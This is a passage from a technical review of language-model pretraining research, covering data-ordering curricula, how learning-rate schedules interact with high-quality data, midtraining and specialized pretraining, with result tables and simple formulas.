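They compared strict sorting with several pacing rules. For pacing, they divided a larger pool of text into ten groups by difficulty and worked through the groups in order. Linear pacing takes the same number of tokens from each group, and quadratic pacing takes more from the harder ones. Inverse quadratic pacing takes 26 percent of its tokens from the easiest group and 0.3 percent from the hardest. An interleaved curriculum goes from easy to hard ten times. The table gives one result for each of the six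 difficulty measures.

| Measure | What it captures | Rule | Result compared with shuffled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio | How compactly a program can store the text | Interleaved | Score 2.2% higher; matched the shuffled model's best in 41.7% fewer steps |
| Fertility | Tokens per word | Linear | Reached 99.5% of the shuffled model's best in 45.3% fewer steps |
| Flesch Reading Ease | Readability | Quadratic | Final score 1.6% higher |
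| MTLD | Variety of vocabulary | Strict sorting | Best score 1.8% higher, with 17.9% fewer steps |
| Number of tokens | Length | Strict sorting | Similar score in 27.5% fewer steps |
| Perplexity | How badly an existing language model predicts the text | Strict sorting | Early lead, then a drop |

Zhang and colleagues report that matching the shuffled model took 18 to 45 percent fewer training steps. The figures near 45 percent are for reaching 99.5 percent of the shuffled model's best score. The largest saving for reaching the full score was 41.7 percent.

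With strict sorting, the sorted and shuffled models trained on the same 10 billion tokens, so only the order differed. Five of the six sorted models led the shuffled one for roughly the first 4 billion tokens. The lead then narrowed, and by the end most of the sorted models were about level with the shuffled one or slightly ahead.

Sorting only the first part of a run gave larger final gains. One model trained on 10 billion tokens sorted by vocabulary, then on 10 billion new tokens in random order, and scored 2.6 percent higher than a model trained on shuffled text throughout. The gain was 3.5 percent when the second phase started from the sorted run's best checkpoint, but that model had skipped the end of the sorted list. Zhang and colleagues continued the run from the best checkpoint to 100 billion tokens, and it finished about 3.1 percentage points ahead. A model with 3 billion weights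 gained 2.0 percent from a similar warm-up on sorted text.

Since some sorted runs did best before they reached the hardest texts, their advantage might have come from leaving those texts out. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained new models on shuffled versions of the texts that three sorted runs had processed up to their best checkpoints. These models did better than the ordinary shuffled model but worse than the sorted runs. The choice of texts therefore explains part of the advantage, and order seems to explain the rest. The test is somewhat biased toward sorting, because the researchers chose each cut-off where the sorted run had scored highest.

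Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Data Teach?*, also found a lasting benefit from changing the start of a run. They looked for texts that help a model form a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of a token and retrieves what came after it. They put 1.2 billion tokens of such text at the front of a 100-billion-token run, keeping the total collection the same. Their model of about 1.5 billion weights reached the ordinary run's final loss after 82 billion tokens and stayed ahead until the end. In a separate test of order on smaller models, the gains appeared in mathematics and code but not in web text.

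At least one developer has used sorting on a much larger scale. *ZGCM-1* (2026) is an open model for mathematics and web search. In its first training stage, of 990 billion tokens, its developers sorted the general text from simple to complex vocabulary. They report that this improved predictions of code and mathematics, which they had not sorted by complexity, and slightly worsened predictions of general text.

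### Sorting by quality, and the learning rate

The usual argument for sorting text from low to high quality is that a model may forget some of what it learns early, so the best text should come last. Earlier studies had found only small gains from this order. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the learning-rate schedule, because the best text arrives as the rate falls towards zero and the updates become smallest. Under the cosine schedule used in the paper, the last tenth of the text gets only about 0.2 percent of the run's total learning rate, compared with 10 percent at a constant rate.

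The experiment used models with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 30 billion tokens of web text. A simple classifier had already scored each page by how closely it resembled good instruction data and popular explanations from an online forum. Both models in each row of the table trained on the same text with the same learning-rate schedule. The table's scores are average accuracies on eight tests.

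| Learning rate | Shuffled | Low to high quality | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 47.80 | 49.37 | +1.57 |
| Constant, with averaged checkpoints | 49.94 | 50.95 | +1.01 |
| Cosine decay | 49.13 | 49.73 | +0.60 |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 50.56 | 50.34 | −0.22 |

Sorting from high to low quality gave the worst results, 45.79 with a constant learning rate and 47.63 with cosine decay. In further runs, sorting improved the loss less when the decay phase was longer or ended at a lower learning rate.

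Simply keeping the rate constant isn't a good solution, because decay also reduces the noise from individual batches. The shuffled model's score rose from 47.80 to 50.56 with warmup-stable-decay. Luo and colleagues therefore tried two remedies. One is to lower the rate only to about a third of its peak. The other is to average the weights of the last six checkpoints, which reduces noise without making the steps smaller. Together, the two remedies and sorting raised the average score by 1.64 percentage points over shuffled text with standard decay. (The paper's main text gives 1.68 points, for a set-up with 29 billion tokens of ordinary web text followed by 5 billion of better text.)

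In the table's simpler set-up, the best sorted model beat the best shuffled one by only 0.39 points. Scores can differ by about that much between seeds, as they did for the three runs of a 3-billion-weight model described earlier, though on different tests. The 1.57-point gain at a constant learning rate is better evidence that order matters, but developers wouldn't normally use that schedule without averaging.

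Luo and colleagues count Zhang's experiments among those that used cosine decay, but Zhang and colleagues report a constant learning rate. Learning rate decay therefore can't explain why the advantage of sorting by difficulty shrank in Zhang's experiments.

Luo and colleagues also analyze a toy model with two weights, both of which should end at zero. Each of the M examples pulls the first weight towards a value between L (the worst example) and 0 (the best), and pulls the second towards a random value. Shuffled training leaves the first weight near the average of the examples, whatever the learning-rate schedule. With sorted examples and a rate that decays over the last T steps, the expected loss is roughly proportional to

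L² (T²/M² + 1/T)

The first term comes from older, poorer examples that still affect the result, and the second comes from noise. If the decay always takes up the last tenth of the run, more examples don't reduce the first term. The best decay length T grows in proportion to M^(2/3), where M is the number of examples. For a million examples, that means a decay of around 10,000 steps, or 1 percent of the run. Sorting helps in this model partly because the low-quality examples consistently pull the first weight in the wrong direction, but real low-quality text may often be merely uninformative.

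### Choosing both schedules together

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (October 2026) examines when specialized text should enter a run. The researchers trained a model with 630 million weights on 200 billion tokens of web text, then continued for 21 billion tokens, of which mathematics made up 10, 25 or about 48 percent. For each share, all runs used the same amounts of mathematics and web text, and only the timing differed. Some runs put all the mathematics in a block at the end, while others introduced it earlier, mixed with web text.

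The better arrangement depended on the learning rate. When the rate fell throughout these 21 billion tokens, mixing gave a lower final loss on mathematics. When the rate was constant, the final block was better. This held for all three shares of mathematics and in a second model with about 3 billion weights.

The researchers explain this with a simplified model of gradient descent in which some features improve only through training on mathematics. How much these features improve depends on the sum of the learning rates over all the steps spent on mathematics. At a constant rate, this sum is the same wherever the mathematics is placed, and putting it last leaves the least noise from earlier training. If the rate falls steadily to zero, the steps are small by the time the model reaches mathematics placed late in the run. When mathematics makes up 10 percent of the training data, the sum is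 ten times as large if it is spread evenly over the run as if it all comes at the end.

The paper proves that, in this model, a final block of pure mathematics is optimal when the learning rate is constant, but not when the rate falls linearly by more than about 37 percent and the share of mathematics is small enough. Under further assumptions about the data, the best schedule for a long run with linear decay starts with web text alone, then mixes in a growing share of mathematics as the learning rate falls, and ends with mathematics alone.

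Developers can also change the learning-rate schedule to suit the data. In 19 sets of runs, each with a fixed data schedule, the best results came from keeping the rate high when the mathematics data was introduced and lowering it only during the last 10 to 40 percent of the remaining steps. A second theorem gives a similar result for long runs with little mathematics, again under simplifying assumptions. Advice to put the best data last is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the learning rate.

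### The same phases in a different order

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models for much longer, on 300 billion tokens. The text was either in random order or sorted by the age at which people usually learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are. They sorted the text after cutting it into sequences of 2,048 tokens, so every run used the same sequences. The models had 14 million to 410 million weights, with two more runs at 1 billion.

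Elgaar and Amiri compared how training progressed by calculating 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint and fitting a hidden Markov model, which divides a series of measurements into a few recurring states. In the models with 14 million weights, training passed through the same sequence of states under random order and all three curricula, but spent different amounts of time in them. With five states, the method can detect only broad differences.

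Results were similar across orders up to about 60 billion tokens. After that, the small models trained in random order got worse at predicting text, and their output layers depended on fewer and fewer directions. The output layers of models trained on sorted text deteriorated less. This difference was large in models with up to 160 million weights, had mostly disappeared at 410 million, and was small at 1 billion.

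Sorting also affected some grammatical skills more than others. On a test of expressions like "at least" and "at most", models with 70 million weights scored 75.5 percent when trained in random order and 43.8 percent when the text was sorted by word frequency. At 410 million weights, the scores were 85.6 and 89.1 percent. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because Elgaar and Amiri selected skills on which scores differed between orders, and they used several random seeds only for the two smallest model sizes.

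The three measures also sort the text by source. Computer code has few recognizable verbs, and many of its words are missing from the lists used for scoring, so it tends to get low scores and come early. Sorting by word frequency put medical abstracts near the middle and much of the general web text late. The verb curriculum ended with lists of verbs and their translations. Elgaar and Amiri therefore attribute the results to order, but not specifically to difficulty. When they reversed the verb curriculum for a 31-million-weight model, much of the accuracy advantage disappeared, but the reversal also changed the order of the sources. Sorting within each source would distinguish the effect of difficulty from that of source order.

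### Faster learning or a different model

In *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026) trained small networks on 96 artificial languages that differed in word order. The training sentences had three to eight words, and the networks saw them either shuffled or sorted from short to long. Sorting made the networks worse at predicting new short sentences but often better at predicting sentences longer than any they had seen in training.

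Sorting the sentences also changed which languages were easy to learn. When one type of network, the LSTM, was tested on short sentences, the difficulty of the 96 languages after sorted training had almost no correlation (0.04) with their difficulty after shuffled training. The difference was larger than the variation between seeds. However, the last stage of sorted training consisted mostly of eight-word sentences and continued until the networks stopped improving, so sorting also changed how many times the networks saw each sentence.

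For general language ability, sorting seems mainly to affect how fast and how well a model learns. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021), a mathematical study of simple networks, similarly found that a curriculum speeds up learning but hardly affects final performance when each example comes only once. The language-model experiments found somewhat larger final gains, up to about 3 percentage points under favorable conditions. In small models, sorting can also change particular skills and how a model handles unfamiliar sentences, so the dataset alone doesn't determine what they learn. It is still unclear whether this is true of large models, because the experiments on them mostly measured losses and average test scores.

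## High-quality data in the last phase of pretraining

The highest-quality text is scarce, so developers have to choose when to use it during training. Few sort the whole corpus by quality, and most save their best text for midtraining. According to Liu and colleagues, midtraining takes up 2 to 20 percent of training in published models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a very short version from Meta. Over the last 40 million tokens, Meta lowered the learning rate linearly to zero while raising the share of its best sources. It then averaged the checkpoints from this phase to produce the final base model.

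Developers usually save high-quality data for the end for the same reason they sort data by quality, which is to reduce forgetting. Waiting also lets them try several mixtures from one checkpoint without repeating the earlier training, and include text that didn't exist when the run began. Safety researchers have started to put text about good behavior into the same phase. The drawback of waiting, as with sorting, is that the learning rate is usually lowest at the end.

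### Trying every tenth of a run

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured how well a model retains text from each part of its training. They took the finished model and calculated its loss on every batch of its own training data, in the original order:

r(k) = L(Bₖ; θ_final)

Plotting r(k) against the step k gives the training re-evaluation curve. All the batches come from one shuffled mixture, so no part of the run has systematically harder text. The curve would therefore be flat if the model retained everything equally well. But the finished model does about as well on the earliest batches as on text it has never seen, and the curve dips later in the run.

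Bergsma and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras expected good data to help most where the curve is lowest. They tested this with models of 610 million weights, each trained on 50 billion tokens without repetition. Of these, 45 billion came from a general mixture with no code from the code-sharing site GitHub, and 5 billion came from a mixture that was 30 percent GitHub code. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, putting the code-rich text in the first tenth of one run, the second tenth of the next, and so on. They measured each model's loss on new text from the code-rich mixture. Under each schedule, the ten models differed only in the order of their training text.

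Under all three schedules, the code-rich text helped most in the tenth of the run where the re-evaluation curve was lowest. One schedule kept the learning rate at its peak until 70 percent of the run, then cut it to a hundredth of that value. The re-evaluation curve rose after the cut, and the code-rich text helped most when it came before. The ordinary training loss would suggest placing valuable text after the cut, because it falls quickly there. When the learning rate fell linearly to zero, the last tenth was best, although the re-evaluation curve turned up again just before the end.

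An earlier paper from the same group, *Straight to Zero* (2025), found the same upturn. Decaying the learning rate linearly to zero gave a pretraining loss about 0.84 percent lower than the best warmup-stable-decay schedule, but the finished model had its lowest loss on batches from slightly before the end of training. A developer with only a little good text might therefore do better to use it all before the last steps.

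Under each schedule, only the best of the ten placements beat mixing the code-rich text evenly through the run. Models trained with that placement also had the worst loss on general text, because the code-rich text had displaced general text from the part of the run that most influenced the final model.

Bergsma and colleagues trained only one model per placement, so small gaps between neighboring tenths may be due to chance. Agreement across schedules is better evidence than any single gap.

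### The weight of each update

Much of the curve's shape follows from the way AdamW combines its updates. At each step, weight decay shrinks the model's weights by a factor of 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. AdamW then adds a new update. The rule can be written as a running average:

θᵢ = (1 − ηᵢλ) θᵢ₋₁ + ηᵢλ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the optimizer's rescaled average of recent gradients, divided by −λ. In the final weights, update i has the weight

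cᵢ = ηᵢλ ∏_{j after i} (1 − ηⱼλ)

The factor ηᵢλ is the update's weight when it arrives, and the product is the fraction that remains after all the later shrinking.

Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, with ηλ at 0.005 up to step 700 and at 0.00005 afterward.

| Update | Weight in the final model |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.00015 |
| Step 600 | 0.0030 |
| Step 700 | 0.0049 |
| Step 1,000 | 0.00005 |

The update at step 700 has about 33 times the weight of the first, which has shrunk over 999 steps, and about 98 times that of the last, which was tiny to begin with. The 100 updates up to step 700 make up 39 percent of the final weights, while the 300 after it make up 1.5 percent.

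At a constant learning rate, the average covers about the last 1/(ηλ) steps. At the higher rate in the example, this is 200 steps, or a fifth of the run. Bergsma and colleagues found that this fraction largely determines the shape of the curve for a given type of schedule. When they changed the batch size, learning rate or weight decay but kept the fraction the same, the shape stayed nearly the same. Models with 111 million and 3.3 billion weights had similar curves. Turning off momentum also hardly changed the shape, so the short-lived effects of optimizer memory that Sweeney measured seem to matter little for where to put good text in a long run.

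### Why weight is not influence

The weights cᵢ don't predict the curve well on their own. In a run whose learning rate rose and fell several times, some early updates kept a large weight, but the finished model still did poorly on their batches. Each update is computed to lower the loss on its batch given the model's parameters at the time. Once other batches have changed those parameters, the same update may no longer lower that loss, and may even raise it.

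Bergsma and colleagues correct for this by multiplying by a power of u, the fraction of the run completed:

predicted curve = 1 − √c(u) · uᵐ

They rescaled the curve, since the formula describes only its shape. The exponent m depends on the amount of data per weight and on how far back AdamW's average reaches. They estimated this dependence from models with 111 million weights, and their predictions correlated at about 0.98 with the measured curves of larger models.

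Even a perfectly predicted curve would show only the loss on old batches, which a model can lower by memorizing their wording or by learning something it can use elsewhere. In another experiment, Bergsma and colleagues took a model with 3.9 billion weights whose learning rate had already fallen to zero, raised the rate again, and trained it on 18 billion more tokens, including 1.3 billion rich in mathematics. At all three learning rates they tried, putting the mathematics halfway through this extra phase, where the curve was low, gave a better loss on new mathematical text than putting it at the end. But the highest rate produced both the deepest dip in the curve and the worst results on new text, which were worse than before the extra training. The curve can therefore help researchers decide where to place data within one set-up, but it is not a reliable way to choose between set-ups.

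The formula also counts only the direct contribution of each update. An early batch whose update has almost vanished could still have affected every later gradient, for example by leading the model to form one circuit instead of another. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, which traces effects through later steps, found that data had a high impact during warmup, a low impact after it, and then a gradually rising impact. Bergsma and colleagues find little trace of early batches and see this as a reason to check such estimates. Both results could be correct if early batches act mainly by changing what the model learns later.

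An update can also have a large weight but no visible effect on behavior. If the model can learn the same grammar from thousands of other batches, removing the batch with the largest weight would probably make no difference a user could notice.

### Annealing in published models

The same calculation may explain why adding practice problems from two collections of mathematics questions, GSM8K and MATH, to the annealing phase greatly improved the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 but not the 405-billion-weight version. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's learning rate fell from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to zero during this phase, which covered the last 40 million tokens. With 16 million tokens per batch, the phase lasted only about three optimizer steps, all of which contributed almost nothing to the final model. They worked this out from the published settings and didn't retrain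 the model. The larger model may also have had less to learn from the problems.

Many reported gains from annealing come partly from the falling learning rate. Bergsma and colleagues discuss an experiment by Parmar and colleagues, who trained a 15-billion-weight model on 300 billion additional tokens. With the same kind of data as before, letting the learning rate fall to zero raised average accuracy from 48.9 to 51.5 percent. If the developer had added new text during annealing, a before-and-after comparison would have included this gain in the text's apparent benefit.

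Repetition also complicates such results. When Parmar and colleagues used their best mixture for the whole additional phase, accuracy was 53.6 percent after 100 billion tokens but 52.8 percent after 300 billion. The shorter run repeated its question-and-answer text about 4 times, and the longer run about 11 times.

In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese video platform Bilibili compared two learning-rate schedules, cosine decay and warmup-stable-decay. They tested each with and without a higher share of curated text (books, encyclopedias, academic papers and similar material) in the last tenth of the run. Warmup-stable-decay with the added curated text had the best average score, 38.10. With cosine decay, the curated text slightly lowered the score. In a separate comparison with no change of data, the two schedules ended with almost the same loss and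 similar scores, so the advantage seems to come from combining warmup-stable-decay with the curated text.

Li and colleagues suspect that the model needs time to adapt to new data and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too small for this. In their comparison of schedules, the rate fell to a tenth of its peak. Under cosine decay, the last tenth of such a run accounts for about 2 percent of the learning rate summed over all steps. If the rate stays at its peak until the last tenth and then falls linearly, that share is about 6 percent.

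They also measured the effect of a small change in the late data. They ran two decay phases of 50,000 steps from the same checkpoint, differing only in whether 7 percent of the mixture was instruction data.

| Test | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 43.75 | 51.21 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 42.75 | 59.57 |
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 12.81 | 28.89 |
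| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 63.21 | 57.80 |

The two datasets differ, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of order. Most of the score differences are still much larger than the gains of up to about 3 points from sorting text by difficulty. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the question-and-answer format, and Li and colleagues released both kinds of model partly so that others could judge how much instruction data inflates test scores.

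Scores can jump without an obvious cause in the data. While training their main model at a constant learning rate, Li and colleagues saw its MMLU score rise from about 26 to 33 between 1 trillion and 1.2 trillion tokens. They had not changed the data mixture and could not explain the rise. If they had introduced new data at that point, people would probably have attributed the rise to it.

### Good data as less noise

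Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, derive the best time for good data from a simplified model of training. In this model, good and bad data teach the same thing, but good data contain less random error. After training for a time T at a constant learning rate η, the expected loss above the unavoidable minimum is roughly

T⁻ˢ + η ∫₀ᵀ K(T − t) σ²(t) / b(t) dt

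The first term is what the model has yet to learn, and a larger s means an easier task. The second term is the accumulated noise, where σ²(t) is the amount of error in the data at time t and b(t) is the batch size. The factor K makes recent noise count more:

K(u) = (u + 1)^−(2 − 1/β)

The number β measures how quickly the features in the data become less prominent, from the most common to the rarest. If β is 2, noise from the last moment of training counts fully, and noise from 99 time units earlier counts a thousandth as much.

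With a constant batch size, good data should therefore come last, when noise does the most damage. But if the batches grow towards the end in proportion to the square root of K, they average out the late noise, so the position of the good data no longer matters.

Zhu and colleagues then choose the batch sizes and the position of the data together. If noise is the main obstacle, the good data can come at any time, as long as the batches get smaller when it does. Smaller batches let the model take more steps on clean text without adding noise faster than before. If slow learning is the main obstacle, the good data should come last, and the batches should stay small until a final increase in size.

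They turned this into a midtraining recipe that reduces the batch size when the high-quality data is introduced, keeps it low for a while, and then raises it. They tested it on a model with 15 billion weights, about 2.4 billion of them active for each token, using 108 billion tokens of midtraining. The model's average score was 1.70 points higher than with warmup-stable-decay and 2.98 points higher than with cosine decay. These gains support the batch-size recipe more than the claims about when to introduce high-quality data.

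Zhu's model assumes that good data are just cleaner data, and this assumption matters a great deal. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* assumes instead that the special text also teaches features missing from general text, and finds that introducing such text early can help when the learning rate is falling. Both theories put good data last when the learning rate and batch size are constant. Zhu's model may be a better fit for a well-edited encyclopedia, and the other theory for mathematics or computer code.

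*Data Schedules* also tested a learning rate that began to fall only when training on mathematics began. A final block of pure mathematics was the best data schedule tested, both with this learning rate and with a constant one. The loss on general text usually rose as the loss on mathematics fell, so the best schedule also depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

### Midtraining as a bridge to fine-tuning

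A base model's scores are only an intermediate result if the developer plans to fine-tune it. Liu and colleagues therefore tested midtraining by its effects after fine-tuning. They pretrained models with 70 million to 1 billion weights on 128 billion tokens, mostly web text, and introduced one of five special data mixtures partway through. They fine-tuned every model on each of four small datasets, with five seeds for each.

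The benefits were specific to the subject of the midtraining data. For the largest model, midtraining with 20 percent code lowered the loss on a Python dataset after fine-tuning from 2.174 to 1.888. None of the other four mixtures changed that loss by more than 0.001. Midtraining on mathematics lowered the loss on mathematics problems from 0.942 to 0.851. A mixture of general instructions had almost no effect on any of the four datasets. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that instruction data produced large gains in test scores before any fine-tuning.

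Liu and colleagues describe midtraining as a bridge between web text and the fine-tuning data. In the smallest models, the gain from midtraining had a correlation of 0.87 with how much closer the midtraining mixture was to the fine-tuning data than web text was, measured only by token frequency. They argue on theoretical grounds that a model that starts closer to its target needs to change less during fine-tuning, which limits how much general ability it can lose. The last layer of the midtrained models did change less during fine-tuning. Afterward, however, their internal activity was very similar to that of models without midtraining.

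Keeping general text in the mixture also helped. The table compares models with 160 million weights after fine-tuning on Python.

| Earlier training | Loss on Python | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 2.314 | 5.254 |
| 20% code from 12.6 billion tokens onwards | 2.134 | 5.079 |
| 100% code from 83 billion tokens onwards | 2.219 | 5.369 |

The model in the last row trained on about 45 billion tokens of code. The model above it, which trained on the mixture, did better with only 23 billion, so the amount of code can't explain the difference. But it also started training on code much earlier, so this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of mixing from the benefit of starting early.

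In further runs with the two smallest sizes, Liu and colleagues varied the starting point and the share of code. Starting early with 80 percent code gave the best results on Python. When the code started at 105 billion tokens, 80 percent was clearly worse than 10 percent. Raising the share didn't make up for a later start. Results got worse as the start moved from 42 to 63 to 84 billion tokens, even though the share of code rose from 10 to 20 to 30 percent and the total amount from about 8.6 to 13.0 to 13.2 billion tokens.

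Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had passed a "plasticity window" and could no longer adapt well. But the runs used a cosine schedule, so the models also trained on the late code at a lower learning rate. If the rate falls to zero at the end, it is about 98 percent of its peak after 12.6 billion tokens and 8 percent after 105 billion. Repeating the test at a constant rate would separate the two explanations. The lower rate doesn't obviously explain why more code was harmful late in training, though. A sudden change in the data may itself be disruptive.

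*Data Schedules* gives an example of such disruption in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. When mathematical data was added abruptly, the distribution of tokens among the experts suddenly became very uneven. Adding the data gradually largely avoided this.

### Pretraining without learning-rate decay

The best learning-rate schedule for a base model may also be wrong for the finished assistant. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights under several schedules, including one that kept the rate constant after warmup. They then fine-tuned every model on the same demonstrations, searching for the best fine-tuning rate for each one, and averaged each model's scores for following instructions, knowledge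 and truthfulness.

At both sizes, the constant learning rate gave the worst loss after pretraining and the best scores after fine-tuning. With it, the 8-billion-weight model's loss was 0.127 higher than with the best decay schedule, but its average score after fine-tuning was 1.1 points higher. The smaller model's advantage was only 0.3 points, small enough to be due to chance.

Yano and colleagues repeated the experiment with a midtraining phase. The table shows some of the results relative to the best schedule that included decay. Lower loss and higher scores are better.

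| Weights | Rate in pretraining | Rate in midtraining | Loss after midtraining | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Constant | Constant | +0.062 | +0.8 |
| 1 billion | Constant | Falls to zero | 0 | 0 |
| 1 billion | Cosine, to a tenth of the peak | Falls to zero | +0.059 | −3.7 |
| 8 billion | Constant | Constant | +0.102 | +1.1 |
| 8 billion | Constant | Falls to zero | 0 | −1.4 |
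| 8 billion | Cosine, to a tenth of the peak | Falls to zero | +0.084 | −4.1 |

The cosine models, which followed a common recipe, did worst after fine-tuning. This may be partly because they began midtraining at a tenth of the peak rate and so took much smaller steps on the selected data. That can't be the whole explanation, since the constant rate also did better without midtraining. It also doesn't explain the gap between the first two rows for each size, because those models began midtraining at the same rate.

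Yano and colleagues attribute the advantage to flatter minima, meaning that small changes to the weights raise the loss less. Models trained at a constant learning rate ended in flatter regions, which earlier work had linked to easier adaptation to new tasks. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, so preference tuning or reinforcement learning might favor a different schedule.

Within each experiment, the pretraining and midtraining data were the same for every schedule, so the difference in behavior came from another part of training. A developer who relied on the base model's loss would have misjudged this difference. Developers can keep both options by saving a checkpoint from before the decay, and Bilibili released one alongside its finished model.

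## A small dataset used in pretraining or kept for fine-tuning

An organization with a small specialized dataset, such as clinical notes or legal filings, usually fine-tunes an open model on it, which costs far less than pretraining its own. DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can still cost more in the long run. DatologyAI, which sells data preparation, tested what happens when a model also trains on the small dataset during pretraining.

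### Music, chemistry and proofs

The main experiment used models with 1 billion weights and three specialized datasets of about 300 million tokens each: chemistry texts, mathematical proofs, and music, much of it melodies written out as text. DatologyAI pretrained every model on 200 billion tokens. It pretrained the ordinary models only on general text and then fine-tuned each on a specialized dataset. For the others, it drew 0.1, 1, 2 or 5 percent of the pretraining tokens from one specialized dataset, repeating it as needed, and then fine-tuned the model on the same dataset. The company calls this specialized pretraining.

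| Dataset | Reduction in loss after fine-tuning | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a larger model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The researchers measured the losses on specialized text they held out of training. The third column shows how much sooner specialized pretraining matched the ordinary model's best result. For music, this took about 114 billion tokens of pretraining instead of 200 billion.

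The last column compares the models with an ordinary 3-billion-weight model that was pretrained on the same amount of general text and then fine-tuned. If the small ordinary model had a loss of 2.00 and the large one 1.97, a small model with a loss of 1.96 would have closed 133 percent of the gap. So on proofs, specialized pretraining beat a model three times the size, though the difference in loss may be slight. DatologyAI estimates that the extra compute used in pretraining is recovered after about a trillion tokens of use, because a smaller model takes less compute to run.

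A reduction in loss of only 1 or 2 percent came with better test scores. With 2 percent of specialized text in pretraining, accuracy rose by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice mathematics problems and up to 4 on music theory.

The gain was larger for subjects that the general text hardly covered. In a separate test, DatologyAI trained small models to translate from English to Japanese. Cutting the share of ordinary Japanese text in pretraining from 10 percent to 0.1 percent raised the benefit of including translations in pretraining from about 2 to about 5 percent.

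### Less overfitting and less forgetting

DatologyAI attributes most of the benefit to reduced overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training examples but gets worse on new ones. In fine-tuning, every batch came from the small dataset, and the loss on new specialized text began to rise after roughly five passes. In pretraining, at most one token in twenty came from that dataset, and the general text seems to have kept the model from memorizing it. A model that had gone through the music dataset 33 times in pretraining still overfitted less in fine-tuning than a model training on it for the first time.

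Specialized pretraining also reduced forgetting. After pretraining, both kinds of model predicted general text about equally well, but the ordinary model had a higher loss on the specialized text. Fine-tuning therefore had to change it more, and its loss on general text rose more than the other model's.

Liu and colleagues make the same argument for midtraining and express it as a formula. If L_P is the loss on general text and L_T the loss on the fine-tuning data, gradient descent with a small enough learning rate η raises L_P by at most

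−η Σ ∇L_P · ∇L_T + c η (L_T(θ₀) − L_T*)

The sum runs over the steps of fine-tuning, and c measures how sharply L_P can curve. The first term is positive when the two gradients mostly point in opposite directions. The second term is the difference between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss L_T*, so it is smaller if the model has already learned something about the subject. The formula gives an upper limit, so actual forgetting may be much smaller.

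### Extra passes and very small datasets

The models with specialized pretraining were trained on the small dataset more times in total, so the comparison varies repetition as well as order. When the dataset made up 2 percent of the pretraining data, pretraining alone included about 13 passes over it.

To address the objection that the extra passes explain the gain, DatologyAI let the ordinary models repeat the specialized data in fine-tuning until further passes would have made them worse. It also searched for the best learning rate and warmup. The comparison is therefore fair for a developer who wants to get the most out of 300 million tokens. But it can't show how much of the gain comes from starting early and how much from being able to repeat the data more often.

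The learning rate is less likely to explain the result here than in most midtraining experiments. DatologyAI used a cosine schedule planned for 2 trillion tokens and stopped after 200 billion, when the rate was still about 98 percent of its peak. The learning rate was therefore nearly the same wherever the specialized text came in pretraining.

DatologyAI advises developers to bring in specialized data "as early in training as possible", but its own results include an exception for small datasets in long runs. It repeated the music experiment with subsets of 30 million and 3 million tokens. After 40 billion tokens of pretraining, mixing helped with every size of dataset. In runs of 120 billion tokens or more, the benefit shrank for the smaller sets, and mixing sometimes made results worse, because the models had trained on the same data too many times. Even if the specialized data makes up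 only 0.1 percent of the training mix, a 200-billion-token run goes through 3 million tokens about 67 times.

For the 30-million-token set, pretraining on general text for 180 billion tokens and then mixing in 1 percent music for the last 20 billion worked better than including music from the start. The model sees the music about seven times this way, the same as with a 0.1 percent share from the start, so the number of passes doesn't seem to explain the whole advantage of starting late. With 3 million tokens of music, the model still overfitted when the music was added late.

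The best share also depends on the length of the run. DatologyAI describes the loss on new specialized text after T tokens of pretraining as

L(T) = A T⁻ᵃ + C + G Tᵍ

The first two terms are the loss on the training text, which keeps falling. The last is the gap between that loss and the loss on new text, which keeps growing as the model repeats the data. A larger share of specialized text speeds up both changes. The best share was 10 percent in runs of less than 30 billion tokens and 2 percent in runs of more than 240 billion.

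Older estimates of how much repetition a model can tolerate may not apply here. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes that many of them come from experiments that repeated an entire dataset, while developers usually repeat only selected parts. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) tested mixtures in which only part of the data was repeated, and also found that loss on the scarce data first falls with repetition and then rises sharply. Enlarging the scarce set with slightly worse text worked better than repeating only the best text more often.

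### One pass, divided between two phases

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of timing in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models with 135 million weights on almost 9 billion tokens of web text, then trained them only on music, a phase they call post-training. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on chemistry, to represent a later user who adapts a model for another purpose.

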